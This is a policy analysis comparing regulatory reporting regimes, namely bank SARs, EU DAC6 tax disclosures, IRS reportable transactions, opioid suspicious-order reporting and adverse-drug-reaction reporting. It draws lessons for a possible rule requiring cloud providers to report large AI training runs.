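The most quoted figure on useless reports comes from a survey of 19 large American banks, which the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* summarises. At the median bank among those that kept count, 4% of SARs led to follow-up inquiries from the police. For currency reports, the average was 0.44%. The banks said that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 SARs, and that they employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this work. The institute is a trade group for the largest banks, and it ran the survey while arguing that the rules wasted its members' money.

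American Action Forum's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* claims that only 4% of suspicious activity reports (SARs) had led to any follow-up, but the survey of 19 banks behind this figure doesn't support that. The figure is a median across some of the banks, not a share of all their reports. It can also leave out SARs that a detective used without contacting the bank, because the bank would then record no inquiry.

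The banks in the survey reviewed about 25 alerts for every SAR they filed, so they were clearly not reporting everything their software flagged. This is evidence against the most extreme version of crying wolf.

Law enforcement staff are much more positive about the reports. GAO surveyed investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies and found that more than 72% had used bank reports between 2015 and 2018. They most often found the reports helpful for identifying new suspects or expanding an investigation. In FinCEN's own survey in 2025, 91% of about 1,400 users called the information valuable, though FinCEN cautions that the low response rate may make the results less reliable.

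Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax authority, found that almost 89% of their investigations in fiscal year 2025 had a main suspect who appeared in at least one suspicious activity report, but only 11.7% had started with a report. In most cases, the investigators already had a suspect and searched the database for the name. Across all agencies, users searched the database almost 64 million times that year.

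This weakens Takáts' argument. He assumes that the agency needs reports to choose whom to investigate, and every useless report makes that choice harder. But someone searching for a name doesn't have to read the 4.8 million other SARs. A bad report still costs the bank money and exposes an innocent person's finances to the police, but it makes a good one only slightly harder to find. A report that didn't help the agency choose whom to investigate when it was filed may therefore still be valuable a year later, when someone searches for a name in it.

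The 89% figure is only limited evidence that the reports are useful, though. Banks file over 20 million currency reports a year, many of them on ordinary businesses that handle cash, so the database must also include plenty of people whom the IRS never investigates. Finding a report also doesn't mean that it helped the investigation.

Of the IRS investigations that began with a report, 89.3% began with a SAR and 9.2% with a currency report, although banks and other businesses filed more than four times as many currency reports. Per report filed, SARs started over 40 times as many investigations. Most SARs still match no active suspect. FinCEN lists about 20,000 SARs from fiscal year 2025 that named suspects in five of the FBI's main crime programs, or 0.4% of the year's total. This count leaves out other agencies' use of the rest.

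FinCEN can also ask banks to search their own records for named suspects. In fiscal year 2025 it sent 1,065 requests, covering 6,883 people and companies, and banks found more than 64,000 matches. These searches give the police information without producing a large number of reports, but only about people they already suspect.

Banks rarely learn which of their reports helped. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act*, published in 2019, found that the Treasury and some police agencies measured how they used the reports but did not consistently share the results with the industry. Without that information, a bank can't adjust its software to produce fewer useless alerts, and its examiner will still notice a missing report.

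### TD Bank

Despite all these reports, TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the United States, overlooked most of what its customers did. On 10 October 2024, it pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that covered money laundering, an inadequate monitoring program and inaccurate currency reports. Its penalties came to about $3 billion. FinCEN's penalty, issued the same day, made up nearly all of the $1.3 billion that FinCEN imposed in the fiscal year.

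According to the Justice Department, TD left about 92% of its transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, outside its automatic monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One of them deposited large amounts of cash at branches and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. TD filed currency reports on these deposits, but in more than 500 of the reports it failed to name the man making the deposits.

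Threshold reports require little judgement, but in this case they omitted the name investigators most needed. A regulator looking only at national totals would not have noticed a problem, because the number of suspicious activity reports rose every year from 2022 to 2024.

In Takáts' terms, TD was like a bank that finds it cheaper not to monitor transactions. It had already paid $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to file SARs about a large fraud, but the penalty evidently did not change its calculation for long. Cautious banks could file defensively while TD neglected its monitoring under the same law. Raising fines for all banks might have made TD monitor more closely, but it would also have given the cautious banks another reason to over-report. Inspectors who check whether a bank's monitoring works can put pressure on the negligent bank alone.

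### Closing the account

A bank can also avoid reporting a risky customer by closing their account. Someone who deals in cash or sends money abroad may set off alerts every month, and each one takes staff time. If the account earns the bank $200 a year, an afternoon of investigation can eliminate the profit.

GAO found that bank branches in the region along the Mexican border filed two and a half times as many SARs in 2016 as branches in other high-risk areas. It estimated that 80% of banks in the region (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had closed accounts because of laundering risk. That figure counts banks, so it doesn't show how many customers lost their accounts or how many of those customers were launderers.

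Closing a launderer's account may be what the law intends, but the bank can then no longer see that person's transactions. Police sometimes ask banks to keep a suspicious account open so that officers can monitor it. A launderer whose account is closed may also move to a bank with weaker checks. Closures can harm honest customers too, such as a shopkeeper who then struggles to find another bank. Because SARs are secret, she can't find out whether one led to the closure or correct a mistake in the report.

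Small banks may have more reason to close accounts, because compliance takes a larger share of their budgets. Among 11 banks that GAO studied, compliance cost about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Some of the banks limited their higher-risk business to control these costs.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has tried to reduce low-value work. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that deposits close to $10,000 do not require a SAR unless there is reason to suspect structuring. They also said banks do not have to write down why they decided against filing, which some had been doing to protect themselves from examiners.

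According to Bolter's *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs* (2026), FinCEN postponed SAR duties for certain investment advisers from 2026 to 2028 at the end of December. The delay gives FinCEN time to adapt the rule to different kinds of adviser.

A broader proposal followed in April 2026. National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* explains that examiners would have to distinguish a badly designed program from mistakes in running a good one. Banks could move staff from low-risk to high-risk customers. FinCEN also accepts in the proposal that no bank can detect and report every potentially illegal transaction.

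According to Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance*, examiners would have less freedom to replace a bank's reasonable judgement with their own, and banking regulators would have to consult FinCEN before taking significant action. Banks had long wanted these changes. *Banks Criticize Slow Pace of AML Act Implementation*, by Williams, reports the Bank Policy Institute's complaint that regulators had created a "check-the-box" system. GAO found that examiners cited about 23% of banks for violations each year from 2015 to 2018, though few of the violations were serious weaknesses in a bank's whole program.

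The proposal moves in the direction Takáts recommended, because a bank with a sound program would have less to fear from an occasional missed report. A bank that left most of its transactions unmonitored, as TD did, should still face penalties. But Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* points out that the proposal does not change the SAR and currency-report rules. It was still a proposal in July 2026. Even if FinCEN adopts it, banks will pay nothing extra for filing a useless report, so those that don't trust their examiners to be lenient will probably keep filing them.

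## Reports of tax avoidance arrangements by advisers

Tax advisers in the European Union have to report a client's cross-border arrangement if it has certain listed features, such as a payment to a related company in a country without corporate tax. Unlike a bank filing a suspicious activity report, they have to report even when they suspect nothing. Many of these arrangements are legal, but governments want to know about them early enough to check the taxpayer or change the law.

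The duty comes from the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2018/822* (2018), known as DAC6 because it produced the sixth version of the EU's directive on administrative cooperation in taxation. National tax authorities upload the reports they receive to a central directory that the other member states can use.

### Who reports, and what makes an arrangement reportable

DAC6 puts the duty to report on "intermediaries", the people and companies who design, market or organise an arrangement, manage its implementation, or assist or advise on it. Simmons & Simmons' *Mandatory disclosure of EU cross-border tax planning arrangements* lists accountants and lawyers as the obvious cases, but banks may qualify too. An intermediary needs a link with an EU country, such as tax residence or registration with a professional association. Someone who merely assists or advises has to report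 only if they know, or could reasonably be expected to know, what they are helping with. According to PwC's *ECOFIN-Council formally accepts the changes to the Mutual Assistance Directive*, a company that devises the arrangement itself may have to report it.

Several intermediaries often work on one deal. Each must report unless it can prove that another has already filed the same information.

The directive lists signs of tax avoidance, called hallmarks, instead of defining aggressive tax planning. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, schemes change constantly, so a definition would soon have been out of date. One hallmark is enough to make an arrangement reportable, but for some hallmarks the arrangement must also meet the main-benefit test. An arrangement meets this test if a tax advantage is the main benefit, or one of the main benefits, that a person could reasonably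 expect from it.

| Category | Examples of hallmarks | Main-benefit test? |
|---|---|---|
| A. How the adviser sells it | The client must keep it secret; the fee depends on the tax saved; the documents are largely standard | Yes |
| B. Typical avoidance steps | Buying a loss-making company to use its losses; sending money in a circle | Yes |
| C. Cross-border payments and claims | Deductible payments to a related company that pays no tax; claiming the same depreciation in two countries | For some |
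| D. Hiding accounts or owners | Using a product that escapes the automatic exchange of bank data | No |
| E. Prices within a group | Transferring rights that are hard to value; moving a business so that the seller's profits more than halve | No |

The intermediary has 30 days to report, starting when it makes the arrangement available, when the arrangement is ready for implementation, or when the client takes the first step, whichever comes first. The European Court of Auditors visited Ireland, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands for *Combatting harmful tax regimes and corporate tax avoidance* (2024), and found uncertainty over what "made available" and "ready for implementation" meant.

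### Testing a royalty payment

Suppose a Belgian software company transfers its source code to a sister company on an island with no corporate tax, then pays €10 million a year to use it. Belgium taxes company profits at 25%, so the company saves €2.5 million a year if it can deduct the payment. An accounting firm in Brussels designed the arrangement.

The arrangement is cross-border because it involves an EU country and a country outside the EU. It also has a category C hallmark, since the company makes a deductible payment to a related company in a country without corporate tax. This hallmark applies only if the arrangement meets the main-benefit test. The zero rate alone does not satisfy that test, so the accountants have to compare the tax saving with the group's other gains.

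If the only other gain is €100,000 a year in lower administrative costs, tax is clearly the main benefit and the accountants must report. But if the sister company can also license the code to customers the Belgian company could not reach, earning the group another €5 million a year, tax accounts for a third of the total gain. Advisers might disagree about whether that makes it one of the main benefits or a side effect. National officials told the auditors that someone needed to specify whether to compare figures this way at all.

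The accountants may have to report anyway, because category E does not require the test. A transfer within a group is reportable if the seller's expected operating profits over the next three years are less than half of what they would have been without the transfer. If the Belgian company expected €16 million a year and now expects €6 million, the transfer meets this condition. The source code may also count as hard to value if nobody has sold anything comparable and its future income is very uncertain. Category E therefore also covers companies that move a business for commercial reasons and save no tax.

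### When the adviser is a lawyer

Suppose a Belgian law firm worked on the arrangement with the accountants. DAC6 lets countries excuse advisers whose reports would breach professional secrecy. It originally required an excused adviser to tell the other intermediaries that they had to report.

Flemish lawyers challenged this requirement, and the EU Court of Justice ruled in their favour in December 2022 (case C-694/20, *Orde van Vlaamse Balies*). If the lawyer notified the accountants, they would learn that the client had consulted a lawyer, and could pass this on to the tax authority. The Court found the notice unnecessary because the accountants already had their own duty to report. A lawyer now has to notify only the client.

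In the second case, C-623/22, Belgian tax lawyers and others challenged the directive more broadly, arguing that terms such as "arrangement" and "intermediary" were too vague. In July 2024 the Court upheld the directive, finding the terms broad but clear enough. It also ruled that only lawyers qualify for the 2022 exemption from notifying other intermediaries. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026), the judgments mean that countries may excuse only lawyers and other professionals who can legally represent clients from reporting. The professionals in this group who are not lawyers must still notify the other intermediaries.

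This would narrow current practice. All five countries the auditors visited excused certain professions from reporting, in some cases including accountants. When an excused adviser works alone, the tax authority depends on the client to report its own scheme. According to the auditors, this can fail when an adviser in one country passes the duty to a client in another, where the authorities interpret the rules more narrowly and don't consider the arrangement reportable. The arrangement then goes unreported in both countries.

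### Half the reports came from Germany

Between mid-2020 and the end of 2023, EU countries uploaded over 53,000 reports. The European Court of Auditors published each country's share, from which it is possible to estimate the number of reports and compare it with the population:

| Country | Share of reports | Approximate number | Per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 49.3% | 26,100 | 310 |
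| Netherlands | 14.1% | 7,500 | 420 |
| Cyprus | 7.9% | 4,200 | 4,500 |
| Poland | 5.9% | 3,100 | 85 |
| Luxembourg | 5.1% | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| Ireland | 3.2% | 1,700 | 320 |
| Belgium | 2.0% | 1,100 | 90 |
| France | 1.9% | 1,000 | 15 |
| Italy | 1.6% | 850 | 14 |

Denmark and Sweden had about as many as Italy. The other 16 countries together accounted for 5.9%, or roughly 200 reports each.

The high figures per person for Cyprus and Luxembourg are unsurprising because both have large financial and advisory industries that serve foreign companies. It is harder to explain why Germany sent 26 times as many reports as France when its population is only about a quarter larger. German companies can hardly be avoiding that much more tax than French ones, so the two countries' advisers have probably been applying the same directive very differently. The totals don't show whether German advisers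 report too much or French advisers too little.

The totals also don't show where the tax was lost, because they count reports by the country that uploaded them, and an adviser with branches in several countries can sometimes choose where to file. The adviser might prefer a country that interprets the hallmarks narrowly or has low fines. Among the five countries the auditors visited, the maximum penalty ranged from €20,000 a year in Cyprus to €900,000 in the Netherlands. The early totals also include older deals, because advisers had to report arrangements begun since June 2018, as Bloomberg Tax's *Getting to Grips with the EU’s New Disclosure Directive* explains.

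A better comparison would be to give German and French advisers the same 100 arrangements and count how many each group would report. The authorities could also check how often inspectors use each country's reports. If inspectors found the German reports useful as often as the French ones, French advisers would probably be missing many arrangements worth reporting.

### Use and cost

For each of the five countries, the auditors checked what the tax authority had done with ten reports concerning that country. Officials had used only eight of the 50 (16%) for further proceedings. The auditors chose the sample partly by risk, so officials may have used an even smaller share of ordinary reports. But the sample was small, and the auditors did not review how the German or French tax authorities used reports. The figure also leaves out any schemes that advisers dropped because they would have had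 to report them.

The form makes the reports less useful. It has no compulsory field for the names of non-EU countries, so the accountants in Brussels could submit a complete form without naming the island. Much of the other information is free text, which software cannot easily sort. Three of the five countries checked only whether the form was complete.

Four of the five looked up reports when an inspector asked, rather than searching the directory systematically. In 2023 the Netherlands introduced software that scores each report on factors such as the value of the deal, the size of the taxpayer and the presence of particular hallmarks. A dedicated team reads the reports with the highest risk. This seems a sensible way to deal with excess reports, provided advisers fill in the fields the scores depend on.

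The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which evaluates the whole directive, acknowledged both over-reporting and under-reporting under DAC6. The Commission expected both to decrease with time but not to disappear while national tax policies differ. Grant Thornton Ireland's *DAC Recast* calls defensive filing a consistent concern, although this is an advisory firm's opinion and not a measurement. None of the five countries had imposed a penalty by the time of the audit, so any defensive filing there was a response to the possibility of penalties.

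Businesses have long complained about the cost. BusinessEurope (2026), an employers' group, singled out DAC6 when it criticised the directive's "disproportionate compliance costs". The Commission's own estimates differ widely. In 2025 it put businesses' yearly administrative costs under the whole directive at €604 million, of which €550 million came from reports on financial accounts. That left €54 million for everything else, including DAC6. In June 2026 it estimated that DAC6 alone cost up to €340 million a year.

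At about 15,000 reports a year, the higher figure comes to more than €22,000 per report and the lower one to at most about €3,600. Either way, most of the money is probably spent on deciding whether deals are reportable, including the many that are not. The US Department of Commerce left out the equivalent cost when it budgeted for reports on training runs. In May 2026, the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board complained that the assumptions and evidence behind the new cost estimates were unclear.

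The Commission puts the directive's benefits at €6.8 billion a year, but all of that comes from reports other than those made under DAC6. The Commission has no estimate of how much tax DAC6 brings in.

### The 2026 proposal

On 24 June 2026, the Commission proposed to cut back the DAC6 duty. The largest change would exempt multinational groups subject to the EU's 15% minimum tax, unless a group member receives a benefit that could lower its tax below 15%. Arthur Cox's *The Recast Directive on Administrative Cooperation* puts the number of exempt groups at about 3,000.

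The Commission may be too optimistic in expecting the minimum tax to neutralise aggressive planning by these groups. If the island's profits were taxed at 15%, the Belgian group in the example would still save roughly €1 million a year instead of €2.5 million, so it would still have a reason to use the arrangement, though a weaker one.

The proposal would also abolish category A, which covers secrecy clauses, fees linked to tax savings and standard documents. The Commission considers those reports of little value to tax authorities. Advisers would have 90 days to report instead of 30, counted from the first binding step, such as signing a contract. They could then write better reports, but the authorities would lose some of the early warning the directive was meant to provide. A report would also have to name any non-EU country involved, which would correct the most obvious fault in the form.

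The changes would apply from January 2028 if the member states agree unanimously. Ireland, which chairs their negotiations in the second half of 2026, wants a deal by the end of the year. Matheson's *The DAC Recast* (2026) calls that goal ambitious.

### American taxpayers who disclose too much

The United States has required similar disclosures since the early 2000s, but it places the duty on taxpayers as well as advisers. A taxpayer must send the IRS a form about any "reportable transaction". There are five kinds:

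- a listed transaction, which the IRS has already identified as tax avoidance, or one substantially similar to it
- a transaction that an adviser offers under conditions of confidentiality for at least a minimum fee
- a transaction in which the taxpayer can recover fees if the tax benefits fail
- a loss above a fixed amount, which for a company is $10 million in one year
- a "transaction of interest", which the IRS thinks may be abusive but has not yet judged

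A company that fails to disclose a reportable transaction can face a penalty of 75% of the tax it saved, up to $200,000 for a listed transaction and $50,000 for others. Advisers must describe the transaction to the IRS, keep a list of the clients who used it, and hand over that list if the IRS asks. The IRS can therefore learn about a new scheme from one adviser's report and request the clients' names only if it decides to investigate.

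In *Overcoming Overdisclosure* (2009), the tax-law scholar Joshua Blank described two ways such rules can produce too much information. Cautious taxpayers disclose ordinary deals because they fear a penalty. Aggressive taxpayers may also disclose, but bury the doubtful deal in so much detail that the IRS overlooks it. They gain the legal protection of disclosure with little risk of an audit. If a company discloses 200 transactions, one of them abusive, an inspector with time to examine ten at random has a 5% chance of finding the abusive one.

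The two groups need different remedies. Cautious taxpayers need clear exemptions. The IRS publishes lists of ordinary losses that companies do not have to disclose. In 2006 it also dropped a category that had covered any deal for which a company's tax return and its accounts differed by more than $10 million, as often happens in ordinary business. Taxpayers who are still unsure can mark their form as a "protective" disclosure. This helps the IRS sort the forms, but an aggressive taxpayer can use the same label.

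Exemptions do little to stop filers from deliberately burying information in their reports. A short form with fixed questions would make this harder, especially if the IRS treated evasive answers as a failure to disclose. Charging for each report, as Takáts suggested for banks, could make the problem worse, because it would discourage cautious filers while someone trying to hide a $50 million tax saving would still pay.

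Updating the American list has also become slower. The IRS used to add transactions by publishing a notice. In 2022 a federal appeals court held in *Mann Construction v. United States* that the IRS should have consulted the public first, and the agency began to replace its notices with formal regulations.

### Listing the features of a cloud contract

A cloud rule could also use hallmarks, such as a reseller between the provider and the user, a cluster set aside for one customer, or a bill paid by an unrelated company. A provider could find these in its contracts and accounts without running a classifier or reading the customer's data.

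But honest customers often use resellers and dedicated clusters, just as honest tax advisers often use standard documents. If 1,000 of a provider's 5,000 customers come through resellers, a rule that made reseller chains reportable on their own would produce 1,000 reports. The main-benefit test would be a poor way to reduce that number, because a tax adviser who designs an arrangement usually knows what the client wants from it, while a cloud provider may know only that the customer wants chips. A provider can, however, measure a cluster's computing capacity. If only 12 of the 1,000 customers have dedicated clusters above a fixed capacity, a rule that required both features would produce 12 reports.

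Some details of DAC6 would transfer well. In a chain of resellers, one company could report and give the others a reference number as proof, as long as its report covered everything the others knew. The reporting form should have compulsory fields for the country of each company in the chain and for the number and type of chips. The rule should also specify where a provider files, for example in the country where the chips are, so that it can't choose the most lenient authority.

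The lawyers' exemption would matter less for cloud providers, because the Court was protecting the relationship between lawyers and clients, which cloud providers do not have with their customers. American providers would still be subject to the Stored Communications Act. Lawyer-client secrecy would matter again if the rule extended to law firms that set up companies to rent chips.

Reporting deadlines would matter more for cloud providers than for tax advisers. A tax authority can often reassess a company years after a deal, so a late report may still help it collect the tax. But a large training run can finish in 90 days, the reporting period that the Commission now proposes for tax advisers. A cloud regulator would therefore need the report when the customer signs the contract.

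The regulator would also have less to check the report against. A tax inspector who reads about the Belgian royalty can look for the €10 million deduction in the company's return. AI developers file no equivalent return on their computing, so the regulator would have to ask the customer for a declaration or compare the contract with deliveries of chips.

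## Under-reporting of suspicious opioid orders and drug side effects

American drug wholesalers have to report pharmacies that place suspicious orders for opioids and other controlled drugs. They usually have to refuse those orders too, so they lose the sale when they report one. Some large wholesalers reported almost no suspicious orders during an epidemic in which more than 300,000 Americans died from overdoses of prescribed and illegal opioids between 2000 and 2017.

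Doctors also fail to report most drug side effects, although they have almost no money at stake. Comparing the two cases helps separate the effect of losing revenue from the effect of having no reason to make the effort.

### Reporting an order and refusing to ship it

Wholesalers that sell controlled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A DEA regulation requires each wholesaler to run a system that identifies suspicious orders and to report those orders to the agency. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for what is unusual.

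DEA added a second duty in a 2007 ruling against the company Southwood. Judge Pillard (2017), in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, explains that after reporting an order, a wholesaler must either refuse to ship it or investigate. It may ship the order only if it finds that the drugs are unlikely to reach the black market.

In Takáts' model of banks, the only burden of reporting is the effort of filing. A wholesaler may also lose profit. Suppose a pharmacy brings a wholesaler $50,000 in profit a year and would switch to another supplier if the wholesaler refused an order. In 2008 the maximum civil penalty was $10,000 for each unreported order, according to the Department of Justice's *McKesson Corporation Agrees to Pay More than $13 Million to Settle Claims* (2008). If the government had a 5% chance of discovering each one, the expected penalty would be $500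 per order. The wholesaler would have to leave 100 orders unreported before the expected penalties matched one year's profit from the pharmacy.

### How a pharmacy's limit worked

Masters Pharmaceutical, a wholesaler that supplied pharmacies across the United States, used a computer program to find unusual orders. For each controlled drug, the program set a limit equal to the pharmacy's highest monthly total in the previous six months. If the pharmacy's orders over any 30 days exceeded the limit, the program held the latest order for staff to review. It also held orders that came more often than before or at odd times.

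Suppose a pharmacy's highest monthly total for oxycodone was 10,000 doses. This month it has already ordered 9,000 and now asks for 3,000 more, so the program holds the new order. If an employee cuts the order to 1,000, the total no longer exceeds the limit and the order can ship. DEA never learns that the pharmacy wanted 12,000. If the employee instead releases the whole order, 12,000 becomes the pharmacy's highest monthly total, and it can order that much every month for the next six months without triggering the same alert.

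This kind of limit also flags many honest pharmacies, while missing a pharmacy that has supplied drug dealers at a steady rate for years. If an honest pharmacy's monthly totals vary at random, each of seven consecutive months is equally likely to be the highest, so a new month will exceed the previous six about one time in seven. A wholesaler with 1,000 honest customers could expect roughly 140 alerts a month for each drug from the size test alone.

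McKesson, one of the country's largest wholesalers, also set monthly limits for its pharmacies and was supposed to report sales above them. The government alleged that the company's distribution centre in Aurora, Colorado, repeatedly raised the limits to avoid reporting. According to DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement For Failure To Report* (2017), staff sometimes raised a limit because a pharmacy asked, sometimes raised it in advance because they saw the pharmacy was approaching it, and set some limits so high at the start that the pharmacy would never reach them.

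Raising a pharmacy's limit can be legitimate, for instance if a cancer clinic opens next door. But if an employee raises it just before the pharmacy reaches it, without finding out why the orders have grown, that prevents the alert that would have prompted someone to ask.

### McKesson's two settlements

DEA officials warned McKesson in September 2005 about excessive sales to pharmacies that filled illegal online prescriptions. According to the Department of Justice, three McKesson distribution centres then filled hundreds of suspicious orders from such pharmacies without reporting them. In 2008 the company paid $13.25 million to settle the claims, without admitting liability, and designed a new compliance program.

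The program did little to increase reporting in Colorado. Between June 2008 and May 2013, McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs there and reported 16 as suspicious, all related to a customer it had recently dropped. Nobody knows how many of the other orders it should have reported, but this pattern suggests that McKesson was reluctant to report customers whose business it could still lose.

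McKesson agreed to a second settlement in January 2017, for $150 million. Fortune (2017) reports that the company acknowledged failing to identify and report some orders. Fortune also calls it a $192 billion wholesaler, which would make the penalty about seven hours of revenue. Wholesalers keep only a small part of their revenue as profit, so the penalty was heavier than that comparison suggests. McKesson also had to accept an independent monitor and stop selling controlled drugs from centres in four states for several years. These terms may have worried the company more than the money.

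### The Masters ruling

Masters had settled earlier claims against it in 2009 for $500,000, and it introduced its computer program as part of that agreement. When the program held an order, staff were supposed to call the pharmacy, check its explanation, and get a list of everything it had dispensed in the most recent month. They could ship the order if it looked legitimate. Otherwise they had to refuse it and report it.

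Staff at Masters deleted some held orders and reduced others until they looked normal. City View Pharmacy explained its large orders by saying that it served two small nursing homes, but Masters had no record of asking for their names. Staff justified other orders as within the pharmacy's limit, even though the program had held them for exceeding it. They also filled orders "with reservation" without telling DEA about their doubts.

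The main legal question was how much evidence makes an order suspicious. An administrative judge at DEA thought Masters had to report a held order only if the company's staff decided that the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs. By that standard, Masters had failed to file one report. The head of DEA applied a much lower standard, which required only slight or inconclusive evidence, and found hundreds of violations. He revoked the company's registration in 2015.

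A federal appeals court upheld the decision in June 2017. It accepted that an order held for unusual size, frequency or pattern is suspicious unless the wholesaler dispels the suspicion. A wholesaler that reports the order and refuses to fill it doesn't have to investigate, but one that wants to ship the order without reporting it must carry out a real investigation.

Masters argued that its program held many innocent orders, which is plausible because honest pharmacies would often exceed a six-month maximum. But the court replied that this made the staff's checks more important, and the staff had routinely skipped them. The court also ruled that reducing an order does not remove the need to report it, because the pharmacy's attempt to buy the larger amount is itself evidence.

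The court also agreed that a pharmacy's orders can be suspicious for other reasons even when they are steady and normal in size. At one pharmacy that Masters supplied, people paid cash for 85% of their controlled drugs. Another bought oxycodone from Masters for $39 when insurers reimbursed only $32, so it was unclear how the pharmacy could make a profit.

### Was the rule too vague?

Wholesalers complained that DEA had never defined "unusual". Industry lawyers objected on FDA Law Blog that the agency had set out its changing views in conference talks, settlements and rulings instead of in a new regulation that companies could comment on. Six months after the Masters ruling, Hull (2018), who had worked on Masters' side, reported in *DEA Administrative Decisions* that the industry still wanted clarification.

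This defence has some merit. Two DEA officials read the same rule and files and reached opposite conclusions about what Masters had to report. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts to Control* (2019) also found that companies seemed to apply different standards, and recommended that DEA define a suspicious order and specify what a report should contain.

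But vagueness can't explain why Masters' staff reduced orders that their own program had already identified as unusual, or why McKesson would raise a customer's limit just as the customer approached it. Employees unsure whether to report an order can ask DEA or report it anyway, without changing the order or the limit.

A stricter rule might have produced too many reports instead. After the Masters ruling, National Law Review predicted that almost all wholesalers would have to change their reporting, and doubted that more reports would help DEA. DEA was certainly making poor use of the reports it already had.

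### The regulator lost the reports

DEA created a database for suspicious-order reports in 2008. About 1,400 manufacturers and wholesalers had to report, but the inspector general found reports from only eight of them in the database. After earlier violations, those eight had signed agreements with DEA that required them to report to headquarters. The others sent their reports to local DEA offices, as the regulation required, and the agency had no procedure for adding those reports to the database.

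When the inspector general's staff asked for the local reports, the DEA could not find them. Local staff had no access to the database until 2017, and one manager called it a "joke". The regulation also did not require companies to explain why an order was suspicious, so even a report that reached the right person might be hard to use.

A wholesaler that reported a pharmacy could therefore lose the sale to a competitor while DEA did nothing about the pharmacy. That would give even a conscientious company less reason to report.

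The inspector general also criticised DEA for allowing manufacturers to make far more opioids. DEA's 2013 production quota for oxycodone was more than four times its 2002 quota. The Healthcare Distribution Alliance, the wholesalers' trade association, emphasised this in its response, according to Chain Drug Review's *HDA’s statement on Inspector General’s DEA report*. The quotas help explain why so many pills were available, but they don't excuse a wholesaler for failing to report a particular pharmacy.

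### Seeing what other wholesalers sell

The companies' other defence was that they could not see their competitors' sales. If a pharmacy bought 10,000 oxycodone doses a month from each of six wholesalers, each wholesaler would see a steady, medium-sized customer, although the pharmacy was buying 60,000 doses a month in total. Two cloud providers would have a similar problem if a customer split a training run between them.

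DEA could see total sales of the most tightly controlled drugs because manufacturers and wholesalers have to report them to a separate database, ARCOS, which receives more than 72 million transactions a year. But most companies report monthly or quarterly, after the sale, and the inspector general found that DEA sometimes had to wait a year for complete figures.

The agency opened part of this database to wholesalers in February 2018. That October, Congress passed the SUPPORT Act, which required DEA to share such data and to create a central database for suspicious-order reports. The Act also made wholesalers responsible for reviewing the shared data and raised the maximum civil penalty for opioid violations, including failure to review the data, to $100,000. A wholesaler that can look up a pharmacy's other suppliers can no longer easily claim that it could not have known about them.

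An improved search tool followed in February 2019. A wholesaler can enter a pharmacy and see how many companies supplied it in the past six months and how much of a drug each one sold. But GAO's *Drug Control* (2020) found the tool awkward to use because it could search for only one pharmacy at a time and each wholesaler had a single login. At two minutes per search, an employee would need more than four working weeks to check 5,000 pharmacies for one drug. Wholesalers also complained that the results lacked detail. For example, a six-month total can't show whether a pharmacy doubled its orders last month.

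DEA launched its central database for suspicious order reports in October 2019. Companies must give a reason for each report they file there, and filing satisfies their legal duty to notify both DEA headquarters and the local office. When GAO examined the system, companies could still report by email, fax or telephone, and some local offices kept paper reports in folders.

Most of the industry representatives GAO asked saw little value in sharing suspicious-order reports immediately. Wholesalers define suspicious orders differently, so one company's report may mean little to another. Sales totals are easier to compare because doses are counted the same way whoever sells them. The totals also include sales to customers that no wholesaler has chosen to report.

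### Doctors and drug side effects

Doctors are often the first to notice that a medicine has harmed someone. Drug regulators collect their reports because trials before approval are usually too small to reveal rare side effects. In many countries these reports are voluntary, and doctors rarely gain or lose money by sending one.

Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies looked for side effects intensively, for instance by examining patients' records, and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the side effects found had not been reported, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%.

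Some of the missing reports may not matter, because an intensive search also finds mild side effects that regulators already know about. But in the studies that looked at serious side effects separately, the median under-reporting rate was still 80% in general practice and 95% in hospitals.

A later review by Elena Lopez-Gonzalez, Maria Herdeiro and Adolfo Figueiras (2009) examined why doctors under-report drug side effects. Nearly all the studies it covered found that doctors wrongly believed they needed to report only severe reactions. About three-quarters of the studies cited a lack of time or interest, and a similar share cited doctors' fear of looking foolish if their suspicion was wrong. Many doctors also thought that one report would make no difference. These explanations come largely from surveys, and doctors may blame a lack of time rather than admit they worry about a complaint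 from the patient.

Trials suggest that fairly small changes can increase doctors' reporting of side effects. In northern Portugal, Figueiras and colleagues (2006) randomly chose areas where doctors received educational visits about reporting. Reports rose about tenfold compared with the other areas, though from a very low level, and the effect faded over the following year. In Sweden, Martin Bäckström and Tom Mjörndal (2006) gave doctors two lottery tickets for each report. Reports rose by more than half but hardly changed in the comparison areas. The Swedish study is weaker evidence because it was short and did not assign individual doctors at random.

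These measures address ignorance and lack of reward. They would probably have done little for McKesson, which had already received a warning and a fine, and whose staff had to weigh reporting a pharmacy's orders against keeping its business.

### Which cause fits a cloud provider?

Lack of reward for the effort of reporting probably explains under-reporting best at a free download site. A moderator who notices something odd about a stranger's model risks little by reporting it, but may not know the rules or may expect nobody to read the report. Training, a short form and an occasional reply from the regulator could all help.

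A cloud provider is closer to McKesson if the customers it must report are also its largest. A single large training run could bring in more than $100 million, and few customers are that large. The sales staff who depend on such a contract may also know the most about it. If they can influence the assumptions the provider uses to estimate how much computing was done, they can keep a customer below the reporting threshold, much as McKesson's staff could raise a pharmacy's limit.

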